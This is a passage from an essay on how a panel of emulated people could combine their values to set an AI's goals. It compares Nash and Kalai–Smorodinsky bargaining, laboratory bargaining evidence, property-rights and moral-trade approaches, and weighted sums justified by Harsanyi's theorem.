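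The rule can even favour gambles. Suppose one act is certain to be worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second. Another act has the same values if a fair coin lands heads, but is worth 1 on the first theory and 2 on the second if it lands tails. With equal credences, a weighted sum ranks the acts equally. The product rule ranks the second act higher because its expected value is 1.5 on each theory, even though the outcome will be worth only 1 on one of them.

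### Choices taken separately and together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the rule's result depends on how a person groups her decisions. They return to Greaves's case of a person divided equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, who faces one choice about killing and another about a donation. Under the product rule, she should toss a fair coin for each choice if she considers them separately. If she treats them as one choice among four combinations, she should let the two die and donate to survival, which is the second-best combination on both theories.

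The compromise gives each theory a gain of 19, measured from that theory's worst efficient result, so the product is 361. Tossing two coins gives each theory an average gain of 10, so the product is 100.

A weighted sum avoids this problem because adding scores issue by issue leads to the same decisions as adding them all at once, as long as every theory regards the two issues as independent. A person who uses the product rule has to apply it to some set of decisions smaller than her whole life, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any choice of that set arbitrary.

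They also examine whether hopeless options can affect the decision. In their example, Abdullah is choosing among grant proposals and is unsure whether only humans count morally or all sentient creatures do. The serious candidates are cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, and eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals. A fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. This is worse than cash transfers on both views, so it shouldn't affect the decision, and Nash's fourth axiom seems to guarantee that it won't.

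But the axiom applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed. If the disagreement point is the worst available result on each view, adding the rat experiment as an option lowers it. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's scores and equal credences, this changes the winner from eradicating the disease to cash transfers. They suggest counting only efficient options when identifying the worst result, which restores the right answer.

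The product rule is less prone to fanaticism than a weighted sum. Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but there are about ten billion billion of them, so maximising a weighted sum may still require her to devote her life to insects. Under the product rule, the scale of a theory's utility is irrelevant, so multiplying the stakes by a billion has no effect.

The rule can still favour an improbable theory in special cases. Suppose disagreement would be a disaster according to the theory in which she has 99% credence, so that this theory would gain 1,001 from an ordinary life and 1,000 from a life spent on insects. The improbable theory would gain 1 from the ordinary life and 2 from the other. The product is then larger for the life spent on insects, because choosing it over the ordinary life reduces the first theory's gain by only a tenth of a percent and doubles the improbable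 theory's gain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, the one that first rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out. They think fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) reach the same tentative conclusion in another version of the paper, also titled *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

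### Which objections apply to people

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt wrote about theories in one person's head, and some of their objections, including the one about drawing lots, look weaker when the bargainers are people. If Ben's utility rises in a straight line, he is indifferent between 25 units and a one in four chance of 100, so a rule that treats them as equivalent respects his preferences. His utility actually rises with the square root of his units, and the rule then favours the 75 to 25 split, which scores 3,248 on the scale of the table above, over the lottery, which scores 1,055.

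Preferring a coin toss also makes more sense when the choice is between people. If only one of two people can have something, many would consider a toss fairer than just giving it to one of them. Someone outside the panel might still want both causes to receive resources for certain, but the product rule would not favour that over a toss unless the delegates were risk-averse.

The objection about grouping decisions arises partly because theories can't ask for a different agenda. Emulated people could notice that they would both gain by settling two questions together and ask to do so, though only for questions they can foresee. If the operators apply the formula to each question as it arises, without letting delegates link them, the panel will miss compromises just as the person with two choices does.

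Emulated people can also refuse to take part, which strengthens the case for bargaining. Treutlein gives an example in which maximising the sum of utilities, after rescaling them to have equal variance, takes one party from 0 to −1 and the other from 0 to 3. A person who stood to lose might leave such an arrangement, which isn't possible for a moral theory. The Nash solution never leaves anyone below the disagreement point, but this guarantee does little for a delegate whose disagreement point is terrible.

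### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule by replacing Nash's fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. They kept efficiency, independence of scale and symmetry, but required instead that a party not end up worse off when the set of options grows and the best result open to the other side stays the same. They showed that these four axioms also lead to a unique solution.

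Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose Ada and Ben bargain alone with equal weights and a disagreement point of zero. Ada's favourite option is worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, and Ben's favourite is worth the reverse. A compromise is worth 7.5 to each, and Nash's rule selects it. Then an option worth 10 to Ada and 7 to Ben becomes available. For any positive utility Ada might have, a lottery can now give Ben more than he could have had before. Yet Nash's rule switches to the new option, because the product of gains rises from 56.25 to 70, and Ben drops from 7.5 to 7.

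The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome that gives each delegate the same fraction of her largest possible gain. Ada and Ben could each gain at most 10, both before and after the discovery, so the solution gives them equal gains, which rise from 7.5 each to about 7.7 each. They reach the higher figure with a lottery that usually picks the new option and sometimes Ben's favourite.

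In the running example, the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both causes 50 units, even if all four delegates count separately. Every delegate has to get the same fraction of her maximum, and the three who share Ada's outlook always get the same fraction anyway, so their number makes no difference. If the panel wants Ada's side to count for more, it has to add weights.

One way is to require fractional gains in the ratio 3 to 1. Ada's side then reaches about 95% of its maximum utility and Ben reaches about 32%, with 90 units going to her cause and 10 to his. Ben does much worse than under the weighted Nash rule with the same weights, because the 3 to 1 ratio applies to utilities. With square-root utilities, that requires a 9 to 1 ratio of resources. If both utilities were linear, both rules would give 75 and 25. A panel that agrees on weights of three quarters and one quarter therefore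 still has to agree on how much to give Ben.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also penalises caution, but slightly less than Nash's rule in Kıbrıs's example. When two parties have equal weights and only one has a square-root utility, the cautious one gets 38% of what they are dividing, compared with 33% under Nash's rule.

For an emulated panel, the choice between the disputed axioms is partly about agenda manipulation. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, someone can raise Ada's share by adding an option that would be wonderful for her and dreadful for Ben, even if nobody would ever choose it, because the rule measures her gain against her maximum, which the new option raises. Nash's fourth axiom prevents this as long as the disagreement point doesn't move, but accepting it means that a discovery like the one above can hurt Ben.

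### What bargainers did in the laboratory

Nash's rule is attractive for a panel because it is independent of scale, but the drawback is that it ignores any information about how large the two sides' stakes are. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, tested whether people also ignore this information. Players bargained anonymously by computer, in pairs, over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If the two didn't agree in time, neither got anything.

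The tickets made utility measurable. Dollar amounts don't measure it reliably, because two players may differ in how they feel about risk. But if the only possible results are winning a prize and getting nothing, a player's utility is the chance of winning, on a scale where the prize is 1 and nothing is 0. Changing the size of the prize only changes the scale, so according to Nash's theory the players should split the tickets equally whatever the prizes are.

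*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports on games in which pairs of players divided lottery tickets that gave each a chance at her own prize. Both prizes were $1 in one game, and they were $1.25 and $3.75 in another. Some pairs knew both prizes, while in other pairs each player knew only her own. With equal prizes, the average split was even. With unequal prizes, players who knew only their own prize still divided the tickets almost equally. But when both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got on average 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets, a split of roughly 67 to 33. A 75 to 25 split would have equalised their expected winnings, so on average they moved about two thirds of the way from an equal split of tickets to equal expected winnings.

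The experiment was small, with 11 pairs in the condition where both prizes were known and 8 in the other, and individual agreements varied a lot. In Roth and Malouf's later experiment, which had 184 games, players divided chips instead of tickets. When one player's chips were worth three times as much as the other's and both knew it, the player whose chips were worth less again got more of them.

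That experiment also weakens the idea that people follow Nash's theory when they can't see each other's stakes. In some games, giving one player a chip meant taking two from the other. If utility rises in line with money, Nash's solution is 75 chips for one player and 37.5 for the other. But players who knew only the value of their own chips split the chips almost equally. Players seem to have equalised whatever they could compare, which was money if both knew the values and chips if they didn't.

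The evidence is more favourable to Nash's fourth axiom. Roth and Malouf describe an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen, in which ten pairs of students divided a dollar and one student in each pair could receive at most 60 cents. All ten pairs split the dollar equally, as they should if the forbidden divisions are irrelevant. If utility were linear in money, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped student 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. A similar cap had no significant effect in Roth and Malouf's chip games. But these results may show only how strongly people are drawn to an even split, since it is such an obvious choice.

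Students bargaining over small sums differ greatly from emulated people deciding what an AI should pursue, but Ada and Ben would have at least as much reason as the students to compare their stakes. If both knew that a unit of resources could save a thousand lives through Ben's cause and ten through Ada's, it would be surprising if they ignored this when bargaining. Operators who let them negotiate freely therefore could not count on a 75 to 25 split.

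The operators could instead impose the formula as an arbitrator would. Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to recommend a division from using it to predict one. Experiments on how people bargain can't refute a recommendation, but they do suggest that delegates would find it unfair if it ignored a difference in stakes that everyone on the panel could see.

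## Divide the resources and let delegates trade

Ada's delegates and Ben need a joint decision only if the 100 units have to stay pooled. The panel could instead give each of the four delegates 25 units to use as they see fit, and let them trade afterwards. Ada's cause would get 75 units and Ben's 25. This is the same split the weighted Nash rule gave, but nobody has to vote, negotiate or report utilities to reach it.

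### From shares to contracts

Philosophers developed this idea, like the parliament, for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The most detailed version comes from Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. On Lloyd's approach, she decides as follows:

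1. She imagines one agent for each theory. Each agent is certain that the theory is true and owns a share of her money equal to her credence in it.
2. The agents can spend their shares on anything she could spend the money on.
3. They can also sign contracts about how they will use their shares, now or later. Neither will sign unless the contract beats acting alone.
4. She does whatever the agents' choices add up to.

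These two agents have nothing to offer each other, so she gives 60% to health and 40% to climate.

Contracts matter when the agents care most about different decisions. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories with equal shares have 100 units to spend today and 100 tomorrow. Today's units can go to D or E, and tomorrow's to E or F. A unit of D is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, a unit of F is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both. If the agents act alone, each gets a total value of 750. If they agree to put all of today's units into D and all of tomorrow's into F, each gets 1,100.

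Often several contracts would benefit both agents, so the approach still needs a rule for choosing one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use Nash's product rule, with separate spending as the disagreement point. Writing alone, Lloyd prefers a rule that needs only rankings, because some moral theories don't rank gambles by their average utility. He lists the efficient contracts that nobody would refuse. An agent's score for a contract is the fraction of the list that she likes no better than that contract, and he chooses the contract whose lowest score is highest. If two agents rank the list in opposite orders, this is the contract in the middle. A delegate could therefore shift the result by adding many slightly different contracts near the end she prefers.

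When there is nothing to trade, shares have a clear advantage over the Nash bargain. Ben's portion under the weighted product rule ranged from about 14 to 40 units, depending on which side was cautious about risk, but with shares he always gets 25. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much money it gets.

Shares also limit fanaticism. A delegate who believes that the fate of ten billion billion insects depends on the panel gets 25 units like everybody else. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives the example of someone with 10% credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of their wealth. She gives away roughly 10% of her money, whereas under a weighted sum she could have to give away nearly everything she can spare.

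The drawback is that shares ignore how much is at stake for one delegate compared with another. Trade lets each delegate concentrate on what she cares about most, but if Ben's stakes became a hundred times larger in every respect, he would still have 25 units and make the same trades. Lloyd considers this objection and replies that moral theories have no common scale. The same claim about people is harder to accept, since almost everyone thinks it is sometimes obvious that one person has more at stake than another.

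### Where the proportions come from

Kaczmarek and colleagues openly assume proportional shares rather than presenting them as a result. They start from a donor who is unsure whether to fund deworming pills or local soup kitchens, and find it intuitive that she should split her money according to her credences. They justify this by analogy with markets, where people own things before they trade, so they think each theory's agent should start with a fair share of the donor's property. But a market works with any initial distribution, including very unfair ones, so the analogy supports assigning ownership before trade but doesn't support any particular set of shares.

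Lloyd argues from scarcity. With unlimited money, the banker could fund both causes fully and her uncertainty wouldn't matter, so her problem resembles the one societies solve with property and trade. This too is mainly an argument for having shares. He comes closest to deriving their size when he discusses things that can't be split, which he would allocate by lottery, with credences as the odds. If the panel drew lots separately for each of the 100 units, with a 25% chance for Ben each time, Ben would get between 17 and 33 units about 95% of the time. With smaller units, his share would tend to be even closer to a quarter. Anyone who already accepts those odds for a single unit therefore has little reason to object to proportional shares of many.

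Plant stipulates the shares and judges them by their results. He works through cases in which the theories agree, conflict or have unrelated priorities, and finds none where the approach clearly gives the wrong answer. He asks why the stronger part of a person wouldn't overpower the weaker, and answers that the weaker part also owns a share of her future time and money, and could refuse to cooperate later. But if a panel sets an AI's aims once and for all, Ben can't refuse to cooperate later, so he would need someone to enforce his property rights.

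One person's credences in moral theories at least provide an obvious way to divide resources among those theories, but there is no similar way to divide them among emulated people. The best argument for giving each emulated person 25 units is probably that none of them produced the resources and none has a better claim to them than the others. This leaves open whether copies should count separately.

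### Trading across moral disagreements

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to his cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

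Trade is especially valuable when people's projects cancel each other out. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Spending all her savings on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the anti-natalist view, and spending them on contraception is worth the reverse. Spending them on malaria nets is worth 3 on both. If the agents representing the two views each spend half the money on their favourite option, the result is worth 0 to both, so they sign a contract to buy only nets.

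Unequal shares make this harder. If the utilitarian agent had 75% of the money, it would get 5 by acting alone, so it would not agree to spend everything on nets, which would give it only 3. Plant suggests that a much richer side may prefer to put up with a little interference than to trade. But Ord points out that opponents can redirect equal amounts to a charity they both like. If one donor plans to give $10,000 to a gun control charity and another plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, each can redirect $1,000. Jane's agents could each move 25% of her savings to nets. The utilitarian agent would then get 6.5 instead of 5, and the anti-natalist agent −3.5 instead of −5.

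Emulated people would also need contracts that hold when circumstances change. Lloyd doesn't want such contracts for moral theories, because he thinks a person's old evidence shouldn't govern her. In one of his examples, an agent gives up control of its 50 units today. In return, the other agent promises to spend about 25 units as the first one wishes if another 100 units arrive tomorrow, which has a 20% chance of happening. If they do arrive, Lloyd would recalculate the contract as if both agents had known this from the start, which cuts the promised 25 units to about 5. Few delegates would accept these terms, which are like those of an insurer who cancels most of the cover after a fire.

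### A private utopia for each person

A more radical proposal extends division to everyone alive. A powerful AI would build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wanted, and people with similar tastes could share one. The proposal's defenders offer it as a lower bound that any reasonable way of combining people's values should at least match. They think most people care little about what happens far away, so a private utopia would give almost everyone nearly all of what they want.

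Critics doubt that people's wishes are so independent of one another, because much of life is competition for status, which is difficult in isolation. Some owners might also fill their utopias with simulated enemies to punish, or with new people created to look down on. Defenders would forbid simulating existing people without their consent. They admit that owners could still create underlings, but consider even this far better than a future in which an AI indifferent to human values takes everything.

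A bargain might not produce such a ban if millions of people wanted to punish somebody whom only a few would defend. One suggested remedy is to bargain twice. In the first round, the AI treats each person's wishes about everyone else's experiences as already satisfied, so nobody has a reason to use bargaining power to hurt others. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second round, in which people's full preferences count. This doesn't solve the case of someone who wants to live through another person's suffering himself, because that is a wish about his own experiences.

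Emulated delegates would have particular reason to insist on the ban, because the data needed to run a copy of Ben would already exist. If Ada's delegates could use their 75 units however they liked, they could run copies of him in misery. Lloyd illustrates the market approach with a gossip who has a right to reveal someone's secrets and can sell that person a promise of silence. Trade of this kind would give Ben only a weak defence, because if he had to buy Ada's restraint, she could profit from threatening to hurt his copies. A panel would therefore have to set some limits on what owners may do before it divided the resources.

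### Decisions that cannot be divided

The agents must also decide jointly on those limits and on whether anyone may alter the AI later. Such decisions can't be divided among them, so Ben can't have a quarter of a ban. Both Lloyd and Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery like the parliament's for these cases, and let the agents sign contracts before the draw.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded mine that has giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other. The rescuer can block one shaft to save the animals there, or do nothing, in which case some of each survive. She is equally unsure whether a canary matters as much as a giraffe or only a quarter as much. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both views, while saving the canaries scores 20 on the first view and 5 on the second. An even lottery between the two rescues averages 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Doing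 nothing scores 16 and 8, which is better on both views, so the agents representing them agree to do nothing whoever wins the lottery.

If there is no such compromise, the lottery decides. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would push him with probability 10%. One of the three authors finds that plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three also offer a version that avoids the draw by using the same deception as the parliament, which has the same drawbacks for emulated delegates.

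They have a new reply, however, to the objection that bargaining gives different results depending on how a person groups her decisions. They propose that she bargain over every plan she can decide on now. The person with one choice about killing and another about a donation can easily consider both at once, which leads her to the compromise. A panel would therefore bundle as many decisions as its delegates can handle, which may be more than an ordinary person could.

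### Goods that everyone values

Separate ownership can also leave a good that everybody values without funding. Suppose utilities are linear, and a unit spent on a side's own project is worth 1 to that side and nothing to the other. A unit spent on a common project is worth 0.8 to each side. Both would rather spend their own units on their own projects, yet both do better if everyone pools:

| What the sides do | Ada's side | Ben |
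|---|---|---|
| Both act alone | 75 | 25 |
| Both pool everything | 80 | 80 |
| Only Ada's side pools | 60 | 85 |
| Only Ben pools | 95 | 20 |

Each side would do best if only the other contributed. Two parties can solve this with a binding contract, since either can refuse to pool its resources unless the other does too.

They still have to decide how much to pool. Ben gains 55 from full pooling and Ada's side only 5, so her delegates might insist on keeping some units for their own project. Ben would still gain if they kept as many as 68. Under the product rule, Ada's side keeps about 22 units if the two sides are weighted equally, and about 45 if the four delegates are. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule and consider the choice unimportant for their purposes. It matters a lot here because the panel has to decide whether the larger number of delegates on Ada's side, which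 already gave it three quarters of the resources, should also give it an advantage in the bargaining.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the same problem on a much larger scale. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and value their own project a thousand times as much as a shared project that everybody values. Acting alone, each would fund their own project. If they all funded the shared one, each would get a thousandth of the value per galaxy but from a million galaxies, so each would be a thousand times better off by their own standards. Ordinary moral trade offers much less when utilities are linear. Two owners who found a hybrid project that was almost ideal for both could at most double the value each gets.

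With so many people, however, contracts may not work. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal blocks the contract. If 90% is enough, each person can refuse and hope that the others will pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar of shared spending at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. If everyone has the same probability of signing, and that probability makes signing and refusing equally attractive, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value shared spending at 0.001%, it almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to her.

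People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to contribute, which would be easier for emulated people than for anyone else. A panel of four could probably manage with contracts, but a world of private utopias could not rely on them. Forethought tentatively prefers to spread power widely but keep a government that can tax everyone for shared goods.

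Forethought is unsure how far these results extend beyond linear utilities. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of the price, as many now seem to do with charity, coordination doesn't increase the total. If returns on private projects diminish, a single dictator may fund more shared goods than many owners who can't coordinate, because one person runs out of private wants sooner. People also need some shared values to coordinate, and they might jointly fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

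People may also prefer to pool within a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist who values her nation's good a hundred times as much as the universal good would rather pool with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people. Ada's three delegates already form such a group, so they gain much less than Ben does from pooling with the whole panel.

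## Add up the delegates' interests

Under a bargaining rule, a delegate does better if she has less to lose when negotiations fail or is less averse to risk, although neither makes her cause more important. Critics of bargaining would rather skip the negotiation and choose the division that gives the delegates the most total utility, counting each delegate's utility in proportion to her weight.

In the running example, Ada has three delegates and Ben has one, so the panel looks for the division that maximises three times Ada's utility plus Ben's. That division gives 90 units to Ada's cause and 10 to Ben's, for a total of about 31.6, compared with 31.0 for the 75 to 25 split. From there, moving one more unit to Ada's cause would raise the utility of each of her three delegates by about 0.05 and lower Ben's by about 0.16, so the total would stay roughly the same.

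Ben gets those 10 units only because returns diminish. If each side's utility equalled the number of units its cause received, a unit would add 3 to the total if it went to Ada's cause and 1 if it went to Ben's, so Ada's cause would get all 100. It would also get all 100 if the weights were 51 to 49. Many people will find that hard to accept. Defenders of the sum can reply that a unit given to Ben benefits one person, when it could have benefited three people by the same amount each.

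### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem behind it. Applied to a panel, its conditions are:

- Each delegate ranks gambles by their average utility.
- The panel as a whole also ranks gambles by the average of some score.
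- If every delegate thinks one gamble at least as good as another, so does the panel. If at least one delegate also thinks it strictly better, the panel ranks it higher.

Any panel that meets these conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of its delegates' utilities, with positive weights.

The reason can be seen on the graph paper, where each plan is a point, with Ada's utility running to the right and Ben's upwards. The third condition requires the panel to be indifferent between two plans whenever every delegate is, so the panel's score for a plan can depend only on where the plan's point lies. The point for a coin toss between two plans lies halfway between theirs, and by the second condition its score is the average of theirs. The score must therefore change at a constant rate along any straight line, and only a weighted sum of the delegates' utilities (plus a constant) does that.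 The weights are positive because the panel must prefer a plan that helps one delegate and hurts nobody.

The Nash product violates the second condition, because it can rank tossing a coin to decide which cause gets everything above either possible result. Some people think a panel should prefer the toss, because it gives Ben a fair chance. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether a ranking of overall good has to treat gambles as Harsanyi requires. People who value equality for its own sake also have a reason to reject the third condition. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 10 each or nothing each, while another gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each person has the same chances either way, so the third condition requires the panel to be indifferent, even though the first toss guarantees equality and the second rules it out. The theorem is therefore most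 persuasive to someone who already thinks a panel should judge gambles only by their possible results, and each result only by how good it is for each delegate.

It also doesn't determine how large the weights should be. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a separate argument Harsanyi made for equal weights. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society, who ranked gambles by their average utility, would want to maximise the average utility of its members. On the panel, she would have a three in four chance of having Ada's outlook. But she would still have to judge whether being Ada with 90 units is better than being Ben with 90, which requires a common scale.

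### Bargaining rules as ways of choosing weights

Even a panel that rejects Harsanyi's argument will usually reach an outcome that maximises some weighted sum. On the graph paper, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and larger totals lie on parallel lines further up and to the right. If we slide such a line outwards until it is about to leave the set of possible outcomes, the last point it touches has the largest total. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it touches a different point.

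This method finds every efficient point if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two possible outcomes. A set with a dent in its edge could have efficient points that no line touches last. Lotteries fill in such dents, because a lottery between two outcomes lies on the line between them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses this to prove that if a machine can choose between policies at random, its policy is efficient for two people exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

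It is therefore possible to work backwards from each rule's answer to the weights that a sum would need to produce it:

| Rule | Units for Ada's and Ben's causes | Weight on Ada's utility if Ben's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with the two outlooks counting equally | 50 and 50 | 1 |
| Nash, with the four delegates counting equally | 75 and 25 | about 1.7 |
| Weighted sum, with the four delegates counting equally | 90 and 10 | 3 |

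The Nash rule sets these weights by dividing each side's bargaining weight by its gain, as the second row shows. Ada's side has three times the bargaining weight of Ben's, but it gains 8.7 while his gains 5, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* therefore classes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as normalisations, or ways of putting different utilities on one scale.

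Every efficient rule implicitly trades one delegate's utility against another's, so a supporter of bargaining can't object that only the sum does this. The sum fixes the rate of exchange in advance, while under the Nash rule the rate depends on the available options and what happens without agreement. This dependence can lead to inconsistent answers when a panel makes its decisions separately, but it can also protect a delegate who would otherwise get very little.

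The equivalence is less useful when utilities are linear, because no weights make the sum prefer a 75 to 25 division to every other. The efficient points then lie on a straight line. Equal weights rank them all equally, and any other weights give one cause everything. Critch also points out that ignoring one party completely can be efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't make a joint policy acceptable.

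### Putting utilities on a common scale

The 90 to 10 answer depends on Ada's and Ben's scales being comparable. If Ben's utilities should be ten times larger, the same weights give his cause about 92 units and Ada's about 8.

Philosophers have studied this problem mostly for moral uncertainty, where the equivalent of the weighted sum is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person scores each option by how strongly each moral theory supports it, multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, and picks the option with the highest total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* how much the choice of scale can matter. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everybody's well-being, and average utilitarianism values the average. If someone sets the scales so that the two theories agree about how much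 is at stake in worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision about population in a world of billions, even if she thinks it is much less likely to be true. If she sets them to agree at an astronomically large population instead, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision.

An obvious fix is to score every theory's best option 1 and its worst option 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this because of cases like Sophie's. She has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The fix makes a single lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Sophie would therefore be forbidden to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory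 were one in a hundred million.

They tentatively prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. If two theories' scores have the same range, this method shrinks the scores more for a theory that puts almost every option at the very top or bottom than for one with a few extreme options and many middling ones. They argue that variance best captures the idea of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions.

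The result depends on which options go into the calculation. If all divisions of the 100 units are equally likely, Ada's and Ben's utilities have the same variance, and the answer is still 90 to 10. But suppose the panel considers only two options, giving everything to Ada's cause or giving 36 units to Ben's and the rest to hers. Ada's utility is 10 under the first option and 8 under the second, while Ben's is 0 under the first and 6 under the second. On the original scales, with weights of 3 to 1, the two options tie at 30. Equalising the variance over just these two options treats Ada's loss of 2 as equal to Ben's gain of 6, so her side wins. In any choice between two options, the majority would win under this method, however much more the minority cared.

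Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore calculate the variance over all the decisions a person might ever face, using the probabilities she would give them before seeing any evidence. This lets some decisions matter more under one theory than under another, and avoids the circular choices that can result from rescaling each decision separately. They admit that this is much harder to apply, but they aim to describe the right decision, not to provide a practical procedure. A panel would need such a procedure, and somebody would have to list the possible decisions.

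### What changes when the utilities belong to people

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that a theory can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps it should have little influence. This objection has less force for a panel, because Ben can be treated unfairly. If influence depended on the stakes, a delegate with extremely strong preferences could dictate most of the panel's decisions, and the others might reasonably refuse to accept that.

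But equal variance could be unfair too. Suppose Ada slightly prefers her cause and Ben would give up almost anything for his. Rescaling would make the two preferences look equally strong. Ada's preference would count in full however weak it became, and would stop counting only if she became completely indifferent. Moral theories may have no true strength of preference for rescaling to distort, but most people believe that one person can care more than another.

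Emulation might give researchers a second source of evidence about how much people care. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that a given difference in self-rated well-being probably means roughly the same thing for different people. Researchers could look across many emulated people for patterns of brain activity that go with particular ratings, then check whether Ada and Ben use the scale differently.

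This would provide a common unit for feelings, but the panel may need a different unit. The utilities in the example come from choices between gambles, and a measure of feeling might not match them even for one person. Ben, for instance, might feel calm about his cause and still be willing to die for it.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a similar objection to Harsanyi. They argued that he had shown at most that overall good is a sum of utilities derived from gambles, which might not measure well-being. For example, if Ben's utility follows a square root only because he dislikes risk, his hundredth unit may do him as much good as his first. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before economists developed such utilities, so Harsanyi was entitled to use them to give it one. A reliable measure based on emulated brains would give it another, and the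 panel would have to choose between the two. Greaves does accept the separate criticism that the theorem alone supports only a weighted sum, not one in which everybody counts equally.

### When delegates disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the delegates agree about how likely each outcome is. Critch showed that if they disagree, a machine following an efficient policy gives more weight over time to the utility of whoever better predicted its observations.

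*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

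To follow it, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot sees. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, while splitting it evenly scores 20. If the weights stayed equal, the robot would always cut the cake in half, and Critch and Russell prove that any fixed weights leave at least one of the two expecting less than 27.

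This is consistent with the claim that efficient policies maximise a weighted sum. The bet maximises a sum with constant weights when it is judged before anybody sees the cake, using each person's own beliefs. The weights shift only when the robot has to act on what it has seen.

Small differences in foresight can have a large effect over many observations. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights, and ten events occur that Ada had considered 90% likely and Ben 80% likely. Ada's weight is then about 3.2 times Ben's. If the AI divides the 100 units at that point, her cause gets about 91. Ada's slightly better forecasting has no obvious bearing on whether her cause deserves ten times the resources of Ben's.

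One response is to reject Harsanyi's third condition when delegates agree on a policy only because they disagree about the facts. Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Greaves cites the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On this view, the panel should use one set of probabilities for everybody. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also say that combining different people's preferences requires one set of probabilities. But some delegates would then have to accept probabilities they reject.

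The bets would shrink if the delegates shared what they know. Critch assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. He calls this unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't, and suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. Emulated people could spend a long time comparing evidence before fixing the AI's policy, although they might still disagree. A delegate who lost a bet would have a reason to demand a new agreement, so the arrangement works only if the delegates can't take back control of the AI.

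### What people choose when the sum and the product differ

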